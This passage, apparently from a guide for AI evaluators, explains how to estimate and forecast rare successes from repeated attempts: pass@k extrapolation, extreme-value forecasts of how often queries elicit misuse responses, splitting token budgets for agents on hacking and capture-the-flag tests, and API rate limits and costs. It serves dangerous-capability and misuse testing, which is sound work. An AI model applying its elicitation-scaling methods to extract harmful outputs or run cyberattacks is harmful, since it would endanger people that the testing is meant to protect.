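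The same paper proves that n attempts per task determine pass@1 to pass@n and, in general, nothing beyond. Even with unlimited tasks, two benchmarks can produce identical counts at 64 attempts per task although one follows a power law and the other improves exponentially. The paper also calculates the range of results at more attempts that is consistent with the counts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, 16 attempts per task imply that between 0.09% and 16.8% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts, the range shrinks to between 6.6% and 6.8%. These ranges assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would take unlimited tasks, so a real evaluation leaves more doubt. Adding tasks therefore cannot replace making more attempts at each one. An evaluator should report a forecast separately from direct estimates and state the distribution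 it assumes.

### Forecasting the worst query at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst queries will be when users send many more distinct queries than the evaluator tested. Kazdan's method, by contrast, predicts what happens when someone repeats the same tasks more often.

For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This can be informative even if no sampled response was harmful. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. It suggests a simple pattern for the highest values after converting each probability p to a score:

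ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given value should fall linearly as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so each step multiplies it by two thirds. The next two values are 1.33 and 0.89, which give forecasts of 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

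The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough for its top ten scores to show the shape of the tail. The main experiments covered 19 misuse topics and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

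On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Because the probabilities were so small, the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

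Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific response, which the team could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. An evaluator whose API does not return these probabilities must sample each query many times. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 or sometimes 500 responses per query, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Sampling 1,000 queries 100 times each would take 100,000 calls. To save money, they suggest dropping queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten. This reverses Kazdan's rule, because the forecast depends on precise values for the queries most likely to succeed.

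In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in the method. They used it on real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. They show that this can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of input, because a line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot reveal it. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none, but ten billion prompts in public use will include about 100.

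### Where the forecasts break down

Fitting a Beta distribution assumes that no task is impossible, so the forecast always climbs towards 100% as k grows. The data cannot confirm this, because even 10,000 failures are consistent with both p = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0, and the difference matters at a million attempts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed 87 of Brown's 140 CodeContests problems on all 10,000 attempts. Its coverage at a million attempts could be about 38%, if those problems are impossible, or close to 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also tried letting a share of tasks have p = 0 in their model, but that share must be estimated from the same failures.

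The forecasts also require independent attempts. If an API returned a cached answer each time, every task would show either all successes or all failures. The fit would then put each task's success rate near 0 or 1 and predict almost no gain from further attempts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems through commercial APIs. On average, the five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Real differences in difficulty and a low temperature could explain this, but the study had no check for caching or for changes in the service over time. A change in the service distorts the forecasts more under adaptive allocation, because the later attempts go mostly to the hardest tasks. Repeating a few easy tasks throughout the test could help detect such a change.

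The model assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to agents that learn from feedback, which Kazdan and colleagues exclude. If an agent has a 1% chance of success on its first try and gains one percentage point after every failure, its chance of succeeding within ten tries is 43%, while the formula for independent attempts gives 9.6%. An evaluator can still use the method by counting the whole sequence of tries as one attempt and starting each new attempt with no memory of earlier ones. The forecast then applies to repeated fresh starts and leaves out anything the agent might learn by continuing.

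Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, and they could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000 with their data. They note that frontier labs need to predict pass@k for k several orders of magnitude larger, but can also "generate far more samples to aid their predictions than we can". They suggest that fitting a power law might become more practical with that much data.

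Access to a model's internals can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered open-weight models to make harmful responses more common, then reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An evaluator with black-box access can't alter the model like this, and 500 ordinary attempts would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful responses if the probability per attempt were one in 10,000.

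## Choose between many short attempts and a few long ones

The calculations so far use a fixed attempt size. With an agent, the evaluator chooses the size by setting a token budget, the most tokens that one attempt may use. An evaluator with ten million tokens can run one attempt of ten million or ten attempts of one million each, and the two can give very different results on the same task.

### When splitting the total pays

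Let F(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds within t tokens. A single attempt that may use the whole total, B, succeeds with probability F(B). If the evaluator divides B equally among k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

Suppose that attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time within one million tokens and 40% of the time within ten million. Ten short attempts then have an 89% chance of at least one success, more than double the chance of one long attempt. Now suppose that another task takes at least two million tokens to solve, and that attempts succeed 60% of the time within ten million. Attempts of one million tokens will all fail, no matter how many the evaluator runs.

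The more reliable a long attempt is, the higher the success rate that short attempts need to match it. If one long attempt succeeds 40% of the time, ten short ones give the same chance of at least one success when each succeeds only 5% of the time. If the long attempt succeeds 90% of the time, each short one needs a 21% success rate. Short attempts are better when an unfinished attempt becomes less likely to succeed with each further token, as happens when an agent has settled on a wrong approach. Long attempts are better when the agent's chances improve as it goes on, for example because it must explore a network before it can do anything useful there.

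### What longer attempts added

McFadyen and colleagues measured both effects. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two hacking tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One test has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, and allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, is the simulated company network and allows up to 100 million.

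All attempts on the five main benchmarks used the same simple agent software. When an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older text with a summary written by the model, so the attempt could continue past the amount of text the model can take in at once. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if a judging model rated three answers in a row as equivalent.

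The team made five attempts per task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was shown after every submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had scored), and a correct answer ended the attempt. Without feedback, it received only a message that its answer had been saved.

The table compares scores at the largest budget commonly used in published tests with scores at the expanded budget. Where published tests set limits in hours or turns, McFadyen and colleagues used their own records to convert them into tokens. Each gain is an average over the models and both conditions, followed by its spread.

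| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
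| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are almost as large as the gains, so the extra tokens helped some models far more than others. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was also larger with feedback (15.5 points ± 12.3) than without it (8.3 ± 7.5).

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small largely because the starting budget was already large. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow between about half a million and 16 million tokens, and the comparison starts at the top of that range. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget, even though that budget is tiny.

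McFadyen and colleagues test whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget by comparing the score there with the score at half that budget. They express the difference as a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and call growth weak if it is below one percentage point. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges were above this threshold, but it is low. With 71 challenges and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the token budget are enough to exceed it.

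### Several answers within one attempt

Long attempts help partly because they allow repeated submissions. Between the first submission and the last, the share of attempts with a correct answer rose by 17.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Attempts on FrontierMath and HealthBench achieved 90% of this gain within three submissions, while those on Humanity's Last Exam needed 12 or 13.

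Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded.

A model that is told whether each answer is right can keep guessing, which is why the team removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Intruders and programmers with good tests get this feedback, but most people with a question for an expert do not. An evaluator should therefore give the model only the feedback that the kind of user being studied would have.

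The scoring rule was generous even without feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The comparison between long and short attempts came out the same under all three rules.

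### One long attempt against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues made that comparison without new runs. They had recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer, so they could work out the result under any smaller token budget. They pooled the two feedback conditions to get ten attempts per task, then used the subset-counting estimate of pass@k, splitting the total token budget equally among the k attempts. The scores below are averages over the six models.

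| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

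Dividing the last column by ten gives the length at which a short attempt becomes worth buying. This length is about 2,000 tokens on HealthBench and 22,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but around a million on FrontierMath and two to three million on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first two benchmarks, the model answers questions without tools, so a new attempt can start answering immediately. On the other three in the table, it works in a computing environment where its actions build on one another, so every new attempt has to repeat the groundwork.

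On FrontierMath, the rise from 0.625 to 0.653 is too small to show that splitting helps. Six models and 12 problems make 72 model-problem pairs, and the rise amounts to two of them.

The HealthBench figure probably exaggerates the benefit. HealthBench awards points, so McFadyen and colleagues had to choose a pass mark. They used the median score, 0.38, which is why single attempts pass half the time. The judging model was also erratic. Compared with two stronger judges, it scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and a similar share too low. The team argues that these errors cancel on average, but a set of ten attempts passes if any one of them does, so one upward error can be enough. If the errors were independent, an answer that should score 0.2 below the pass mark would pass 17% of the time with one attempt and 84% of the time with ten. The errors actually clustered on particular conversations,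 which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable. The same judging model wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so such errors are unlikely to explain a rise of 19 points. But the two sides of the comparison probably did not use the same number of tokens. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on this benchmark ended because the model kept repeating its answer, compared with 46% with feedback. A single attempt could use five million tokens but seldom came close. Since an evaluator pays only for tokens used, ten attempts may cost considerably more than one, even when their token limits add up to the same total.

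### Why newer models gain less

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting. When the six models are compared in pairs, the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 pairs on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

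A breakdown by task suggests why. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. However, they did not use significantly fewer tokens to solve them on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

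The more reliably a model solves a task in one long attempt, the less extra attempts can add. An older model might solve a task 10% of the time within one million tokens and 30% within ten million. Splitting ten million tokens into ten short attempts raises its chance from 30% to 65%. A newer model might solve the same task 15% of the time within one million tokens and 90% within ten million. Although it is better at both lengths, splitting lowers its chance from 90% to 80%. Splitting also helps less as models become able to solve new tasks, because these are often the hardest ones, and a short attempt may end before the model has made any progress.

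The trend is based on six models, and on FrontierMath one problem changes a model's score by more than eight points, so the individual reversals could be chance. If the trend has continued in models released since, a protocol of many short attempts that suited 2025 models will underestimate what late-2026 models can do.

### Token budgets in hacking tests

The clearest cases of tasks that need long attempts come from AISI's own hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests, run alongside Irregular's, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to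 estimate success rates precisely. For the same reason, the late successes show only that a handful of short attempts failed, not that short attempts could never solve those tasks.

The results from The Last Ones are clearer. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert 20 hours. It reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million each would very probably have seen ten failures. With 100 million tokens per attempt, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

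The time a skilled person would take on a task roughly indicates how many tokens an attempt needs. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared this time with the fewest tokens that any observed agent needed. The token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. A fixed token budget therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and these may be the ones that matter most for judging danger.

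AISI nevertheless keeps a budget of 2.5 million tokens for some of its published results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the limit makes models from different years comparable but understates what the latest ones can do. AISI is measuring the time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate a horizon for the best models, because its tasks are too short and the models succeed too often.

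Keeping a token limit fixed so that results stay comparable can greatly lower the measured time horizon. For frontier models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The trend over the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

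A low token limit may still be enough to show which of two models is ahead, but it is a poor guide to whether either can carry out a long attack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones, using five attempts per task at 2.5 million tokens. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

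### How long to make each attempt

To find a good attempt length, an evaluator can run a few pilot attempts at the largest token budget they can afford and record how many tokens each success used. The evaluator can then use these records to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget without running more attempts, as in McFadyen and colleagues' reanalysis. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way at the start of a long attempt as in a short one, which may not hold if the prompt states the limit. The table shows an invented task with a total budget of 100 million tokens.

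| Token budget per attempt | Success rate per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0% | 50 | 0% | no successes |
| 10 million | 4% | 10 | 34% | 250 million |
| 20 million | 15% | 5 | 56% | 133 million |
| 50 million | 25% | 2 | 44% | 200 million |
| 100 million | 30% | 1 | 30% | 333 million |

The best choice here is five attempts of 20 million tokens each. A single attempt keeps improving up to 100 million tokens, but after 20 million, continuing raises the chance of success less than starting again would. The rule is therefore to run each attempt until a new one would help more, and to use the remaining tokens for more attempts of that length.

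AISI credits Irregular with proposing cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. Both organisations found that on difficult challenges, cost per success first falls as the token budget per attempt grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest. Evaluators should do this separately for hard tasks, because easy tasks supply most of the successes in a mixed set and shift the lowest point towards shorter attempts.

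Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, derived a similar rule for tasks that award a score, such as packing shapes tightly, where an agent can always improve on its last solution. They rate solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one person keeps the best of ten independent attempts and another makes only one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person has ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many equal, independent attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. A single attempt is worth continuing as long as its rating rises faster than that.

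Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems. The agents often beat the yardstick early on, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below the yardstick at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens into three attempts. Three attempts beat one long attempt by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short attempts by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%. They suggest that an agent commits early to one type of solution and then has trouble switching, so only a fresh start gives it a real chance of finding a better one.

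The crossing point is specific to the task. The same agent's average curve for that family of problems crossed the line at a different point, so an evaluator cannot apply the length from one task to another without checking.

Stopping unpromising attempts early also frees budget for new ones. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in ten categories of long tasks rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between an early and a late checkpoint, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The paper's stopping rule forecasts each run's further progress from its record so far and from other models' histories. In replays of recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lost 2.4% of the score on one benchmark and 3.3% on another. Such a rule is risky for an evaluator looking for rare successes, because a small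 average loss could consist entirely of the few late successes that the test was meant to find. Zheng and colleagues also found that models with similar early scores can make quite different progress later.

The pilot itself can mislead. If full-length attempts succeed 10% of the time, five of them will all fail 59% of the time, and the evaluator will have no successes from which to choose a length. Partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in The Last Ones, then says more than the pass rate. At the other extreme, when every run succeeds, as Constantin reports of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the remaining tokens are better spent on a harder task. (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off in that test.)

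### Report a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of token budgets instead of at a single budget. Scores at small budgets show what someone with little money could do, and scores at large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. They also advise comparing generations of models at the same budgets over a wide range, since a newer model's advantage may appear only near the largest budgets.

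Published results rarely include enough detail to compare many short attempts with a few long ones. Of 61 sources the team reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not report the number of attempts per task. A usable report gives both numbers, along with the rules for resubmission, the feedback the model received and how the software shortened the model's history.

Even a full curve describes only one way of running the model, so a flat curve may reflect the limits of either the model or the agent software. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, deliberately simple agent design and did not try methods that mix long and short attempts, so they regard their scores as a conservative lower bound. They add that 12 FrontierMath problems are too few for firm conclusions about that benchmark, and that newer models may have been trained on the public problems.

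AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer help a model solve new tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, which would help evaluators who cannot afford that minimum.

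## Work out how many attempts the prices and rate limits allow

Once an evaluator has chosen a length for each attempt, they can calculate how many attempts an API account allows. Money, tokens per minute and requests per minute each set a maximum, and the lowest one applies:

attempts possible = the smallest of

- money ÷ cost per attempt
- minutes × tokens per minute ÷ tokens per attempt
- minutes × requests per minute ÷ requests per attempt

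A single question takes one request, so in that case the last line is minutes × requests per minute. An agent sends a new request at every step, and one run can take more than a thousand requests. Money means the evaluator's own funds or the account's monthly spend cap, whichever is smaller. The figures below use list prices from early December 2026 and standard accounts, without the special terms some evaluators negotiate.

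### What the per-minute limits count

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The limits depend on the model and the account's tier, which rises automatically with continued use. The table covers Claude Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2.

| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Requests per minute | Opus 5.5, input / output tokens per minute | Fable 5.2, input / output tokens per minute |
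|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million / 400,000 | 500,000 / 100,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million / 1 million | 1.5 million / 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million / 2 million | 4 million / 800,000 |

A new organisation may begin in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than Start, so an evaluator who opens an account just before a test may not get even the limits in the first row. The limits apply to the whole organisation, so colleagues share them. Some models, such as Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, also share one limit, so testing them at the same time is no faster than testing them one after another.

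Anthropic enforces these limits with a token bucket, in which each request draws from an allowance that refills continuously up to a fixed maximum. Under a limit of two million output tokens per minute, the allowance refills at about 33,000 tokens per second. Because it stops refilling at the maximum, an evaluator who runs nothing overnight has no extra allowance in the morning. A burst of requests can also exceed the limit even if the total for the minute stays within it. For example, Anthropic says the API may enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

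Companies also limit how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic lets an account go one step above its recent peak each minute, and the size of the step varies by model. OpenAI advises accounts that have reached one million input tokens per minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes about two and a quarter hours.

An evaluator needs to run many attempts at once to come near these limits. If a model generates 80 tokens per second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes about four minutes, and the evaluator would need more than 400 simultaneous attempts to use two million output tokens per minute. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and does not guarantee that much capacity, so a real test will probably run more slowly than the rate calculated with the formula.

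Anthropic counts output tokens toward its rate limit as the model produces them. OpenAI, according to *Rate limits*, counts each request as the larger of max_tokens, which is the user's cap on output, and an estimate based on the request's length. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens. An evaluator who sets max_tokens that high for attempts that usually need 20,000 will use up the limit 6.4 times as fast as one who sets it to 20,000. OpenAI therefore recommends a setting close to the expected length. That is sensible for most customers, but it would cut off the longest attempts, which on hard tasks may include the rare successes. An evaluator can run a short pilot to find out how much room to leave.

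### Monthly caps and the tiers at OpenAI and Google

When an Anthropic account reaches its spend cap, the API rejects further requests until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless the account gets a higher limit sooner. Agent runs in progress stop too, because their next step is a new request, so the evaluator has paid for runs that have no result.

OpenAI has three paid tiers, and an organisation moves up as its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. The limits below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. (OpenAI's Build tier has no connection with Anthropic's tier of the same name.)

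| Tier | Monthly limit | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Batch queue, in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million | 200 million |
| Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million | 15 billion |

Google shows each customer's per-minute limits only in that customer's account. Google's *Rate limits* does give monthly caps, together with a limit on spending in any ten minutes, which applies to some accounts depending on their billing history. These were the figures in late September 2026:

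| Tier | How to qualify | Monthly cap | Spending per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Link a billing account | $250 | $10 |
| Tier 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days after the first payment | $2,000 | $50 |
| Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days after the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 |

An evaluator with less than a week to test a model before its release, as AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not get from a first payment to Google's Tier 3 in time. According to Google's *Billing*, when a billing account reaches its cap, the company suspends service for every project on the account until the next monthly cycle.

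These numbers go out of date quickly. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted that Anthropic's top tier allowed two million input tokens per minute. Accounts on the Start tier now get that much for Opus 5.5. In the month of that post, OpenAI raised the entry-level limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens per minute to 500,000. The entry-level limit for GPT-6 Astra is now a million. As the per-minute limits have loosened, spend caps have become the main constraint for small accounts.

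### A budget for 100,000 short attempts

Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt uses 20,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning. That is 100,000 attempts and two billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output from Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens, so output alone costs $0.40 per attempt and $40,000 in total. Batch processing, in which the evaluator submits requests together and collects the answers later, would halve that to $20,000.

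On the Scale tier, two billion tokens at two million per minute take about 17 hours. The job uses 100 requests per minute, less than 1% of the tier's request limit. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token and has a lower output limit, so the same job would cost $80,000 and take about 42 hours.

On the Start tier, the $500 monthly cap pays for 1,250 attempts, and at full speed the account would reach it in about an hour. The tier's output limit would let the evaluator finish all 100,000 attempts in three and a half days, but the spending cap would spread them over 80 months.

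The next table applies the same calculation to all three companies. It uses GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million output tokens, and Gemini 4 Argon, at $20. Google's times come from its ten-minute spending limit, and the last row uses the lowest Tier 3 cap.

| Account | Attempts the monthly cap buys | Attempts at each of 100 tasks | Shortest time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | 1,250 | 12 | 1 hour |
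| Anthropic Build | 2,500 | 25 | 50 minutes |
| Anthropic Scale | 500,000 | 5,000 | 83 hours |
| OpenAI Build | 500 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI Launch | 5,000 | 50 | 25 minutes |
| OpenAI Grow | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Google Tier 1 | 625 | 6 | 4 hours |
| Google Tier 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 7 hours |
| Google Tier 3 | 50,000 | 500 | 17 hours |

In every row, an account working at full speed would reach its spending cap within four days, so over a month the cap limits the number of attempts before the rate limit does. The OpenAI times assume that max_tokens is close to 20,000 and ignore the gradual build-up in traffic, which would more than double the time for Grow. The entry-level accounts allow five to 12 attempts per task. With 12 attempts, an evaluator has an 11% chance of seeing at least one success on a task where p = 1%. If all 12 fail, the 95% upper bound on p is still 22%.

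Prices can also change during a project. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that Argon's output price rose from $10 to $20 per million tokens on 1 December. An evaluator who budgeted $20,000 for the job in November would now need $40,000.

Input is also billed, at $4 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. If each prompt is 5,000 tokens long, 100,000 attempts send 500 million input tokens, which adds $2,000, or 5% of the bill. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, which might hold a large part of a program's source code, would bring the input to ten billion tokens and add $40,000 instead. Sending that much input on the Scale tier would take 1,000 minutes, as long as the output takes to generate.

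Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The company keeps the processed form of a prompt for a short time, and later requests that begin with the same text reuse it at a lower price. For Opus 5.5, storing a prompt costs $5 per million tokens for five minutes or $8 for an hour, and each reuse costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal input price. Reusing the 100,000-token prompts across all attempts would cost about $2,000, plus $50 each time the evaluator stores all 100 of them for five minutes. Tokens read from the cache do not count towards Anthropic's input limit, so the output limit alone determines the speed.

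### Budgets for agent runs

Evaluators can use published costs to estimate how many agent runs they can afford. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy, the harder of its simulated networks, at $168. At that price, $500 pays for two runs, $5,000 for 29 and $200,000 for 1,190. Ruling out a success rate of 10% takes 29 straight failures, which would cost about $4,900. Ruling out 1% would cost about $50,000, and ruling out 0.1% about $500,000.

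Budgeting from a median is risky because the total bill depends on the mean, which a few very long runs can pull well above the median. Successful runs can also cost less than failed ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An agent usually stops when it has finished, but one that keeps failing may go on until it has used its whole token budget.

Other tasks cost much less. The thousand runs against OpenBSD by Carlini and colleagues averaged under $20 each. At the other extreme, the writer Drew Breunig estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost $12,500 if it used the full 100 million tokens AISI allowed.

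Breunig's figure works out to $125 per million tokens, counting every token in the run. But most of the tokens in a long agent run are text that the software sends again, because each request includes the run's history. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, about 650 of them written by the model and the rest returned by its tools. Suppose also that the software replaces the history with a summary when it reaches 130,000 tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues' software did. An average step then sends about 65,000 tokens, so 100 million tokens last about 1,500 steps. Of those 100 million, roughly one million are output, three million are new input and 96 million are repeats that the model can read from the cache.

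The table shows the cost of this run, calculated in three ways. The last row treats Breunig's $125 as an output price. For all of Anthropic's current models, input costs a fifth as much as output, and for most of them, reading from the cache costs a tenth as much as input. At those ratios, the input price would be $25 and the cache-read price $2.50.

| Model | Every token at the output price | Input at its own price, no caching | With caching |
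|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,000 | $416 | $54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4,000 | $832 | $89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5,000 | $1,040 | $184 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2,000 | $416 | $51 |
| A model with output at $125 | $12,500 | $2,600 | $459 |

On these assumptions, $12,500 is about 27 times too high. Even if the model wrote more, with ten million of the tokens as output, 15 million as new input and 75 million as repeated input, the run would cost only about $1,900. The $184 estimate for GPT-6 Astra is close to AISI's $168, but AISI's figure is for a newer model and may not reflect a run of the same length, so the agreement supports only the estimate's rough size.

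Caching also changes how many runs fit within the rate limits. In the formula, each run uses about 1,500 requests, three million tokens of uncached input and one million of output. With Opus 5.5 on the Scale tier, the output limit is the tightest and allows an average of 120 runs per hour. Without caching, all 99 million input tokens would count toward the input limit, which would allow only six runs per hour. On the Start tier, the $500 cap pays for nine runs with caching and one without.

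Even if the rate limits allow many runs at once, no single run gets faster, because an agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. If each step takes ten seconds, 1,500 steps take about four hours. An evaluator with a deadline should therefore check the length of one run as well as the total.

Several smaller details can raise the bill:

- If a security scan keeps the agent waiting for ten minutes, a five-minute cache expires. With Opus 5.5, storing an average history of 65,000 tokens again costs about $0.33, while reading it from the cache would have cost about a cent. Paying for one-hour storage throughout raises the cost of the run from $54 to $63.
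- OpenAI charges twice as much for input, and one and a half times as much for output, on any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Software that shortens the history at 130,000 tokens never reaches this threshold.
- Web searches cost $10 per thousand through Anthropic's API, and the text they return counts as input.

### What the savings do to the estimate

Prompt caching does not directly affect p. The model still samples a new answer for each attempt, unlike with the cached answers mentioned earlier, so the attempts remain independent.

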